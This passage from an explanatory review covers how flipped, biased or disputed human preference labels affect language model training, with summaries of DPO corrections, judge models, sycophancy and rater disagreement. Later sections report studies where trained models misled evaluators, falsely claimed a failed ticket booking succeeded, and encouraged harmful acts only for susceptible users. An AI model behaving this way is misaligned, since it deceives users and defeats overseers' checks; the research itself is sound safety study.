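$$L_e(d) = \ell(d) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,d.$$

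The second term pushes the model equally hard towards every recorded label, right or wrong. This works on average because right labels outnumber wrong ones, but in the analysis by Chowdhury and colleagues, reaching a given quality takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons as it would without flips. A flip rate of 20 per cent requires 2.8 times as many, and a rate of 40 per cent requires 25 times as many.

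An older technique, *label smoothing*, uses $(1-e)\,\ell(d) + e\,\ell(-d)$ instead. It stops a model from becoming too confident in any one label, but it pulls preferences towards an even split a second time. In the bridge example, it lowers the fitted preference from 0.74 to 0.64 and the gap from 1.05 to 0.59.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared these losses by training GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier's ratings as the ground truth. When they flipped 40 per cent of the labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 on average, label smoothing scored 0.83, and the corrected loss scored 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on unflipped labels. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in tone, which made the task easier than judging most chat answers.

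### When the flip rate is unknown or varies

The derivation assumes that the developer knows $e$. If the true rate is 20 per cent and the developer assumes 10, the fitted preference for the right date is (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.8, and part of the shrinkage remains. If the developer assumes 30 per cent, it is (0.74 − 0.3)/0.4 = 1.1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no finite gap minimises the loss, and training keeps widening the gap. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $e$ by cross-validation, which means testing several values on held-out data. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) replaces the flip rate with another adjustable number, but developers may have to tune that for each application too.

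Correcting for the average error rate can fail, even when that average is right, if users make more mistakes on some questions than on others. Suppose users never err on half the questions and err 40 per cent of the time on the rest, for an average of 20 per cent. With $p = 0.9$ throughout, the observed rates are 0.9 and 0.58. Correcting both as if 20 per cent of the labels were flipped gives 1.17 and 0.63, so the model becomes far too confident on the first half, while its gap on the second half reaches only 0.55. On a question where 60 per cent of the labels are wrong, the reward model already prefers the wrong answer, and the correction strengthens that preference.

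Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore estimate a separate flip rate $e_x$ for each comparison. A small model predicts it from features such as the lengths of the two answers. Their loss is

$$-\log\big[(1-e_x)\,\sigma(d) + e_x\,(1-\sigma(d))\big],$$

which applies the formula for the observed rate to one comparison at a time. When $e_x$ is 0.2, this loss keeps 73 per cent of DPO's push towards a label that the model already considers 90 per cent likely. It keeps only 23 per cent of the push towards a label that the model considers 10 per cent likely. If $e_x$ exceeds one half, it pushes the other way.

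To test the method, they flipped labels in UltraFeedback, a collection of compared answers, choosing which labels to flip based on the answers' features. The table shows how often the small model Pythia-1B then correctly ranked test pairs with unflipped labels.

| Training loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 |
| Corrected loss with a single rate | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 |
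| Separate rate for each comparison | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 |

The single-rate correction helped at 20 per cent but did worse than no correction at 40 per cent. It also did worse at 40 per cent in two of three other tests, which used different data or larger models. The separate rates worked well partly because the errors in the test followed a pattern that a model could learn. A label flipped only if a formula based on the features gave a high enough value. Users' mistakes may be much harder to predict from the length of an answer.

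A model can get worse at ranking answers without its own answers getting much worse. When Xu and colleagues flipped 40 per cent of the preference labels, ordinary DPO left Pythia barely better than chance at ranking pairs. A judge model still preferred Pythia's answers after DPO to its answers before DPO 64 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent when they flipped none.

A simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) shows more directly what a single-rate correction misses. The true preference was a weighted sum of an answer's features, and label flips depended on a feature that should not have mattered. The angle between the true and fitted weights, which is zero if training has learned the right relative importance of every feature, was 0.153 when every label was correct. With flipped labels, it was 0.591 for ordinary DPO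 and 0.592 for the corrected loss. The correction reduced the total error in the weights from 0.666 to 0.556, so it recovered some of the strength of the preferences, but the model still gave the features the wrong relative importance.

### Letting the model judge the labels

Two methods from 2026 use the model's own preferences to decide which labels to trust. Luo and colleagues give each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means using the label as given, one half means ignoring it and 0 means reversing it. Training starts with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weights of labels that strongly conflict with the model's preferences. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) mixes three losses for each pair, which treat the label as correct, flipped or a tie. The third loss discourages a strong preference either way, which would suit the vegan pasta if most people had no reason to prefer either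 recipe.

Luo and colleagues tested the methods on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons with randomly flipped labels. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of a version trained by DPO without added flips. A score of 50 means the two were equally good.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
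| Label smoothing with the true rate | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Corrected loss with the true rate | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability weights | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The corrected loss recovered only about a third of the damage at a 30 per cent flip rate, although the rate it used was exactly right and the same for every comparison. Too little data may explain this. Under the formula from Chowdhury and colleagues, that flip rate requires about six times as many comparisons, but the training set stayed the same size.

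The two newer methods did well at every rate of planted errors, but not only because they repaired those errors, since both also beat ordinary DPO when none were planted, with scores of 53.8 and 52.8. UltraFeedback may contain errors of its own, or the methods may help in some other way. Luo and colleagues also found that PLC-DPO directed no more of its correction at the flipped pairs than chance would predict. Their own method directed 51 per cent of its correction at the 30 per cent of pairs that were flipped, yet the two methods had nearly equal scores. Cho and colleagues report better targeting by PLC-DPO in their own test, in which 20 per cent of pairs were flipped. When a flipped pair was compared with an unflipped one, PLC-DPO gave the flipped pair more weight in the "flipped" category about 73 per cent of the time.

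No method can reliably identify a wrong label from one person's choice when the answers are close in quality. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true gap $d$, and had no other reason to suspect the label, would be wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(|d|)}.$$

This assumes that flipped and unflipped labels are equally common. The chance of a mistake is 10 per cent for a gap of 2.20 and 40 per cent for a gap of 0.41. If careful judges would split 60 to 40, choosing the less popular answer is weak evidence of an error.

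Both methods also favor the model's judgment when it confidently contradicts a label. Suppose the model is sure that a bridge opened in 1921, and a user correctly objects that it was 1912. The resulting label looks flipped, so training may ignore or reverse it and make the model more confident in its mistake. Cho and colleagues train with ordinary DPO first to reduce this risk, but acknowledge that the method can fail when the model and the earlier version it started from share systematic errors.

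### How often software misreads users

In these experiments, researchers planted the errors and knew how many there were. With real chats, a developer first has to find the feedback, which adds more errors. To measure these errors, Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Two annotators separately labelled about half of the conversations to check their agreement. Liu and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini the same task with two prompts, one from earlier research and an improved one.

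| Task | Agreement between annotators (kappa) | Accuracy, earlier prompt (%) | Accuracy, improved prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback or none | 0.70 | 31.5 | 41.6 |
| Positive, negative or none | 0.74 | 30.1 | 55.4 |
| Positive, four kinds of negative, or none | 0.60 | 22.3 | 49.0 |

The annotators agreed well, so the task is not too vague to do consistently, but the software did it badly. The accuracy figures are not quite consistent. Merging "positive" and "negative" into "feedback" can't make the same predictions less accurate, so the first two rows must come from different calculations. In the more detailed results for the second task, only 30 per cent of the messages that GPT-4o-mini marked as negative feedback were negative feedback, and it found 58 per cent of all the negative feedback. The results for the first task are better, with 61 per cent of the marked messages containing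 some kind of feedback. A stronger model might do better.

Suppose, though, that 70 per cent of the marked messages are not complaints, and that a revision based on one of these is as likely to be worse than the original as better. Half of the labels from these messages would be wrong. Even if every real complaint were justified, the flip rate would be 35 per cent, and a developer using the corrected loss would need about 11 times as much data as with error-free labels.

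A real complaint can also have more to do with the request than with the answer. Requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M that drew complaints averaged 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 for qualities such as specificity and complexity, compared with 0.31 for random requests. WildChat showed no difference. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of answers in either collection, so they were not a common cause of complaints.

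### Whether training on complaints helps

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of a complaint improves a new answer. From each collection, they took about 1,000 requests whose answers had drawn negative feedback. GPT-4o-mini answered each request twice, first seeing only the request and then also seeing the original answer and the complaint. A reward model compared the two new answers.

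When the reward model's input included the user's complaint, it preferred the answer based on that complaint 48 per cent of the time for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 44 per cent for WildChat. When the input included only the original request, the figures fell to 19 and 9 per cent. A vegan pasta recipe would produce this pattern, because it suits the user who complained but seems oddly restrictive as an answer to the original request. But even with the complaint included, the reward model did not favour answers that used it.

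The researchers then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 new answers of each kind. They tested the models on MTBench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, and on 500 longer, more complex questions from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the results.

| Source of requests and model | MTBench, without complaint | MTBench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
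|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised the MTBench score in three of the four cases and lowered the WildBench score in all four. Training on answers based on complaints left Vicuna below the 26.0 it had scored on WildBench before any of this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely. They did not remove complaints that expressed only one user's wishes, and the misread messages may also have done harm.

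### Fixes that a judge model misses

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that user feedback does help and that judge models fail to detect the benefit. Part of their evidence comes from the experiment in which models repaired planted errors with and without a simulated user's reply. OpenAI's o3 model answered 500 hard questions, and Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty copies of each answer, each with a different kind of error.

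- It swapped a cause and its effect, so that raising interest rates caused inflation instead of responding to it.
- It removed a crucial detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from deleting every user.
- It replaced a name, number or software library with a plausible wrong one.
- It reversed a piece of logic, for instance by telling readers to install a program only if they were not administrators.

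This produced 2,000 faulty answers. Human annotators checked 64 of them and confirmed that 92 per cent were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B revised the answers, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked each revision against a description of the fix. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3 per cent of the answers even without feedback, which left little room for feedback to improve the result.

The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 cases from real conversations, after filtering out feedback that seemed to reflect only personal wishes. By their measure, feedback raised the share of issues fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen3-8B. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback, it more often chose the one written without feedback. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of real answers, it chose that version 55 per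 cent of the time and the one based on feedback 33 per cent.

That preference might be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the problem and one was better written. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. A good judge should choose the fixed answer every time.

| Answers and revising model | Cases | Judge chose the fixed answer (%) |
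|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6 |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8 |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0 |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0 |

When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in a planted error, it chose the original at least 96 per cent of the time. It did much worse when the answers also differed in wording and layout. Revisions with feedback made more substantive changes, and the researchers conclude that the judge gave too much credit to style.

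The judge may also lack the necessary knowledge. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 87.7 per cent of the time for errors it could repair both with and without feedback, but 72.2 per cent of the time for errors it could repair only with feedback. A developer who filters revised answers with such a model may discard the most instructive corrections.

### Why the dispute remains open

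The experiment with planted errors shows that accurate feedback contains useful information. The results from real conversations are weaker evidence, because "fixed" there means only that the revision did what the user asked. If a user wrongly insists that the bridge opened in 1921, changing the date to 1921 counts as a fix. A reviser that has read the request also has an advantage on this measure over one that hasn't.

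People also disagreed with the measure far more often on real conversations. On planted errors, human annotators and the judge model agreed well about which revisions had worked (a kappa of 0.81), but on the 63 real cases that the annotators could assess, kappa was only 0.24. This undermines the finding that the judge chose the fixed answer in as few as 34 per cent of real cases. That finding relies on the same measure to identify the fixed answer, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been good choices.

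Even a fairly accurate measure can distort such a small subset. Suppose the measure wrongly counted 5 per cent of the planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash repaired without feedback as unrepaired. Both revisions would then be sound in nearly 90 of the subset's 205 pairs. The judge would have little reason to prefer the revision based on feedback in those pairs, so its true accuracy on the others could be well above 54.6 per cent.

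Liu and colleagues' reward model preferred the answers based on complaints slightly less than half the time even when it could read the complaints, so a judge's ignorance of the feedback doesn't fully explain their results. A preference for polished writing could have influenced both that comparison and the WildBench scores, but the same kind of GPT-4 scoring showed gains on MTBench.

The two studies also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback on an answer helps a model correct that answer. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they trained no model. Liu and colleagues trained models on complaints that included misread messages and personal wishes, then tested them on other people's questions. A complaint that helps a model correct one answer could still be a poor guide to answering different questions.

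A more direct test would combine the strengths of both studies. Researchers could keep only complaints about faults that matter to everyone and check the proposed corrections against sources. They could then train one copy of a model on revisions written with the complaints and another on revisions written without them. Comparing the copies on new questions with known answers would keep the result from depending on a judge model's preferences.

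## Errors that human judges share

Collecting more labels can make up for random mistakes, but not for a mistake that most people make. Suppose an answer about the bridge cites an engineering report that does not exist, and the citation looks so ordinary that 60 per cent of raters miss the problem and approve the answer. If $n$ raters judge independently, and $n$ is odd, the majority is wrong with probability

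$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{\,n-k}.$$

The table compares this citation with a clumsier one that only 40 per cent of raters miss.

| Raters | Majority wrong if 60% miss it (%) | Majority wrong if 40% miss it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 68 | 32 |
| 25 | 85 | 15 |
| 101 | 98 | 2 |

A reward model has the same problem. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the answer with the invented report to an honest one, the fitted reward gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, in favour of the invention. The observed share will typically fall within about 5 points of 60 per cent with 100 comparisons and within about half a point with 10,000, so the extra labels only make the estimate of the wrong preference more precise.

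High agreement between raters doesn't rule out a shared error. If 90 per cent of raters missed a fabrication, two raters picked at random would agree 82 per cent of the time, and a developer who checked only agreement would think the labels were good.

### Confident prose

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone hides its errors. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made some answers cautious and others authoritative. The researchers asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and mark whether each answer contained a factual error. They also carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as containing a factual error.

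| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction about style | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The researchers found more errors in the authoritative answers than in either of the other two groups, while the crowdworkers found fewer. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so the rise they found from 20.3 to 24.6 per cent could be chance, but the gap between 24.6 and 2.2 per cent is far too large for that. The cautious answers probably had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

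The raters had little time to look anything up. Their fee and median hourly pay imply that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers, which they also had to check for several other kinds of error. In an earlier experiment by the same team, raters agreed fairly well about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but raters also agree when they all overlook the same error.

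Overall ratings depended even less on accuracy. A separate group scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, so a reward model trained on those scores could easily learn to favour a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that this happens. Llama 2, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, but the models differed in many other ways.

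### Agreeable answers

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though they also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

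The team also collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write a persuasive paragraph supporting each one and another refuting it. Five crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, chose between each pair. They usually chose the refutation, but less often when the misconception sounded more plausible. Taking a majority vote would reduce errors on misconceptions that fool fewer than half of raters and increase errors on the rest.

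The reward model for Claude 2, trained partly on human preferences, scored the false paragraph above a bare "I don't think that's right" 95 per cent of the time. That comparison is a little unfair, because a full paragraph has other advantages over a single sentence. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but it still scored the falsehood higher for 45 per cent of the hardest misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues selected each false paragraph from 4,096 attempts, so these figures describe unusually persuasive falsehoods.

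Two studies from late 2026 narrow the conclusion that human preferences teach models to flatter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They had a judge model score how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more, equally or less agreeable than the other.

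| Dataset | More | Equally | Less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | 1.5 |

The differences were often largest when the user was right, with some troubling exceptions. For mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries. The instructions, questions and answers also differed between the two, so the different raters may explain only part of the gap.

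Even perfect raters could teach a model to agree too much. If users are right 80 per cent of the time and raters always choose the true answer, the answer that agrees with the user wins 80 per cent of comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones would then give agreement an advantage of $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this kind of overgeneralization and suggest rebalancing the data, but they did not test it.

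In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested whether preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on successive versions of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning alone, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the test of capitulation, it lowered the score for two of the three models.

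Human preferences could still have had an indirect influence if chat models trained on them wrote some of the example answers used in fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. Some forms increased during reinforcement learning, which did not remove the behaviour. Together, the studies suggest that preference labels often fail to correct sycophancy a model has already learned, and sometimes add to it.

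### More convincing without being more correct

A model can also learn to exploit the limits of what raters can check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged models' work from before and after reinforcement learning. The models answered questions about long passages, arguing for their answers, and wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

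The researchers used three rewards. Two came from reward models, one trained on judgments people made without a time limit and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. The third, for programming, required a program to pass only the two simplest tests, to imitate how the students checked programs. Training barely improved correctness under any of the rewards, but people approved the work more often.

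| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

On the reading task, training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from less than half to well over half. A larger panel would have caught more of the typical wrong answers than a smaller one before training, but fewer afterwards.

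The trained models invented more convincing statistics, quoted passages selectively and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but its error was easier to find.

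When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the trained models misled people far less often. These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, which may have learned to be persuasive more easily than to be correct. Rewards based on a thorough automatic check don't favor persuasion, but models could still learn to mislead people on questions with no such check, including many that users dispute.

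### Errors that nobody reports

Raters judge every answer they receive, whereas users object only to problems they notice and choose to mention. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, such as a plausible false date. Users notice half of the obvious errors and 2 per cent of the subtle ones, and half of the users who notice an error object. The developer receives 25 objections to obvious errors and one to a subtle error. If training then removes every obvious error, objections fall by 96 per cent, but errors fall by only half.

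The users who give feedback are not a random sample. Most users in LMSYS-Chat-1M had come to compare models, while those in WildChat had received free access in return for sharing their chats. Liu and colleagues found that negative feedback was common in the later turns of conversations and praise was rare. Users who left after a bad first answer are missing from this feedback. Praise is also a doubtful sign of quality, because the requests before it were slightly more toxic than average. In examples the researchers read, users praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused.

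Political loyalty affects what people choose to check. In a 2022 study of Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes, Allen, Martel and Rand found that contributors were more likely to flag posts from the other political side. The flags could still be correct. MIT Sloan reports that professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the posts flagged as misleading, and at least one professional agreed with the flag in 86 per cent of cases. Requiring only one to agree is a lenient standard.

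Accurate flags can still overstate one political side's share of errors. Suppose two sides each publish 100 misleading posts. Contributors from side A correctly flag 60 of side B's posts, while side B's contributors, who are fewer, correctly flag 20 of side A's. A model trained on these labels would get three times as many examples of errors from side B as from side A. The formula that Community Notes now uses to reward agreement across viewpoints doesn't correct this imbalance, because it can only score notes that someone chose to write.

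### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

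The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a reward can change which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63 if user ratings make up 10 per cent of the total, but loses by 0.72 to 0.64 if they make up 40 per cent.

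OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably increased it further. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI did not report a test of the ratings alone, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

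Before the launch, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Such trials measure success partly by thumbs ratings, so this one was poorly suited to revealing a bias in those ratings. OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company promised to add one and to let testers' doubts block a release even when user trials look good.

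### When only a few users reward bad answers

A model can also learn to treat a small group of users badly without losing the approval of the rest. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some rewarded encouragement, while the others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 per cent rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from the conversation and encourage them, while giving the others good advice.

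A simplified calculation shows why. If each user gives 1 to the kind of answer they reward and 0 to the other kind, giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98, and encouraging everyone earns 0.02. Encouraging only the 2 per cent who reward it and giving everyone else good advice earns 1, the highest possible average. A developer who watched average ratings would see only a small improvement, and in the experiment, standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no change.

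In another task, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Any user without access to the tool's output could believe this false claim, so the problem wasn't limited to a vulnerable minority.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using a judge model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The users were language models with simplified reactions, so the experiments can't show how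 often this would happen with real people.

### Remedies and their measured effects

A remedy doesn't have to make every rater reliable, because a modest improvement in individual raters can make the majority much more reliable. If better tools reduced the share of raters who miss the invented engineering report from 60 to 45 per cent, the chance that a majority of 101 raters would be wrong would fall from about 98 to about 16 per cent.

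| Remedy | Shared error it addresses | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expert raters | Confident prose hides mistakes | Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in about 11 times as large a share of authoritative answers as crowdworkers did |
| More time | Wrong answers look right on a quick reading | After training on untimed judgments, people with three minutes still accepted 24 points more of the wrong answers |
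| Tools for looking things up | Raters accept false facts they can't check from memory | No comparison with and without tools; crowdworkers told to search still missed most errors |
| Separate scores for truth and style | Tone raises the overall rating | Overall ratings followed errors more closely when raters checked for errors first |
| Critiques written by models | Raters overlook flaws | People confirmed a serious problem in 24 per cent of "flawless" answers that CriticGPT criticised, compared with 6 per cent when second raters had no critique |
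| Rewards checked against the truth | Agreeable falsehoods win | False answers to the hardest misconceptions fell from about 75 to about 25 per cent |

Most of these figures measure how well people judge answers, not how much a model improves when trained on their judgments. The last row comes closest to measuring that improvement. Sharma and colleagues had a model write up to 4,096 answers to each misconception, with instructions to be persuasive and wrong, and then selected the best. Selecting with Claude 2's reward model gave the higher figure, and selecting with an idealised judge that always preferred a truthful answer, if there was one, gave the lower. Human raters can't match this judge on questions they don't know how to check.

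The result for expert raters reflects both expertise and care, because the researchers checked the answers more thoroughly than crowdworkers paid per pair. The result for more time is also indirect, because Wen and colleagues gave extra time to the people whose judgments trained the reward model, not to those who later judged the answers. They did not test whether evaluators with more time would have caught the deception.

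Separate scores help only if raters can judge truth independently of an answer's other qualities. Hosking and colleagues tested this by showing raters some answers to the wrong question. The raters marked these as less factual as well as irrelevant, even though an answer to a different question can be true. Developers may therefore get better results by having different people check facts and judge style, although the study did not test this.

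Models that write critiques or judge answers can also be biased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judge instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. They had selected values likely to favour agreement, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

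None of the remedies in the table finds errors in answers that nobody questions. To find those errors, a developer has to check a random sample of answers, including ones that users liked. In the earlier example, half of the 200 errors were subtle, but only one of the 26 objections concerned a subtle error. A random sample of 100 answers would contain about 10 subtle errors, and a checker who opened every source might find them.

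## When competent judges disagree

Careful checkers who open every source can still label the same answer differently. Suppose the first traffic crossed a bridge in December 1912 and the official ceremony took place in 1913. Two historians who know both facts may disagree about whether an answer that says the bridge opened in 1912 is correct. Neither has made a mistake, so a developer can't treat either label as an error to correct.

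### Four reasons for disagreement

| Reason | Example | Is there a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous claim | "Opened" could refer to the first traffic or the ceremony | Yes, for each meaning |
| Different background knowledge | A page dates the first tram crossing to 1912, but only one judge knows that the company ran empty test trams before the opening | Yes, and sharing the fact should settle the matter |
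| Different standards of proof | One judge accepts a single newspaper report, and another wants a second source | Only once someone has set the standard |
| Different values | One judge calls a date that is a year out a trivial slip, and another calls it serious | Not one that evidence alone can settle |

Real disputes often mix these reasons. In *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five clinical experts checked health claims from Reddit against the same abstracts of randomised trials. One user believed herbs could help with "regulating the cycle". Some experts took this to mean easing menstrual symptoms, while others took it to mean skipping menstruation. The user actually hoped herbs would keep an ADHD medicine working all month. The experts considered that premise mistaken but disagreed about whether it should affect the verdict.

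Another user had read that pineapple juice was good for sinus trouble. If the claim means relief within days, it is false. But Joseph and colleagues point out that one expert might call it a minor inaccuracy, because the juice may help slowly, while another might call it a dangerous falsehood, because patients could rely on the juice instead of treatment. The two experts could agree on the medical facts and still label the claim differently.

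### More judges and more context

If disagreement were only noise, collecting more judgments would reveal a single answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with a task close to judging whether a source supports a claim. Raters read one sentence, assumed it was true, and used a slider to show how likely it made a second sentence. The researchers collected 50 ratings for each of about 500 pairs and removed unreliable raters, which left an average of 39 ratings per pair.

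For each pair, the study fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several to some of the ratings, then tested both on ten held-out ratings. Most pairs had one consensus, but in 20 per cent a second cluster accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings, and mixtures generally predicted the held-out ratings better. The rating for one such pair depended on whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. More raters would only make the two groups easier to see in pairs like this.

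More context didn't reduce disagreement among raters either. In another experiment, the variance of the ratings was 0.34 when raters saw two words, 0.41 when they saw two sentences and 0.56 when they saw a paragraph. For example, raters agreed that boating might or might not involve picnicking. But after they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group thought the text ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group still thought it left the question open.

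Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this evidence preliminary, because long texts also tire raters. Tiredness should spread ratings out without dividing them into camps. The researchers' measure of clustering rose from words to sentences but hardly changed from sentences to paragraphs. The extra text was also ordinary Wikipedia prose, not chosen to resolve the raters' doubts. A sentence explaining which event counts as the opening would probably help the two historians more than a page about the bridge. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement on such tasks to doubt about whether two sentences refer to the same thing. Clearer instructions could remove that doubt.

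### Causes of divided preferences

When raters compare whole answers, they have even more to disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where nobody felt strongly. The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why raters disagreed, and allowed for several causes per pair.

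| Cause | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38 | 44 |
| Layout | 20 | 32 |
| A request with several valid readings | 20 | 22 |
| Taste, for instance in poems | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |

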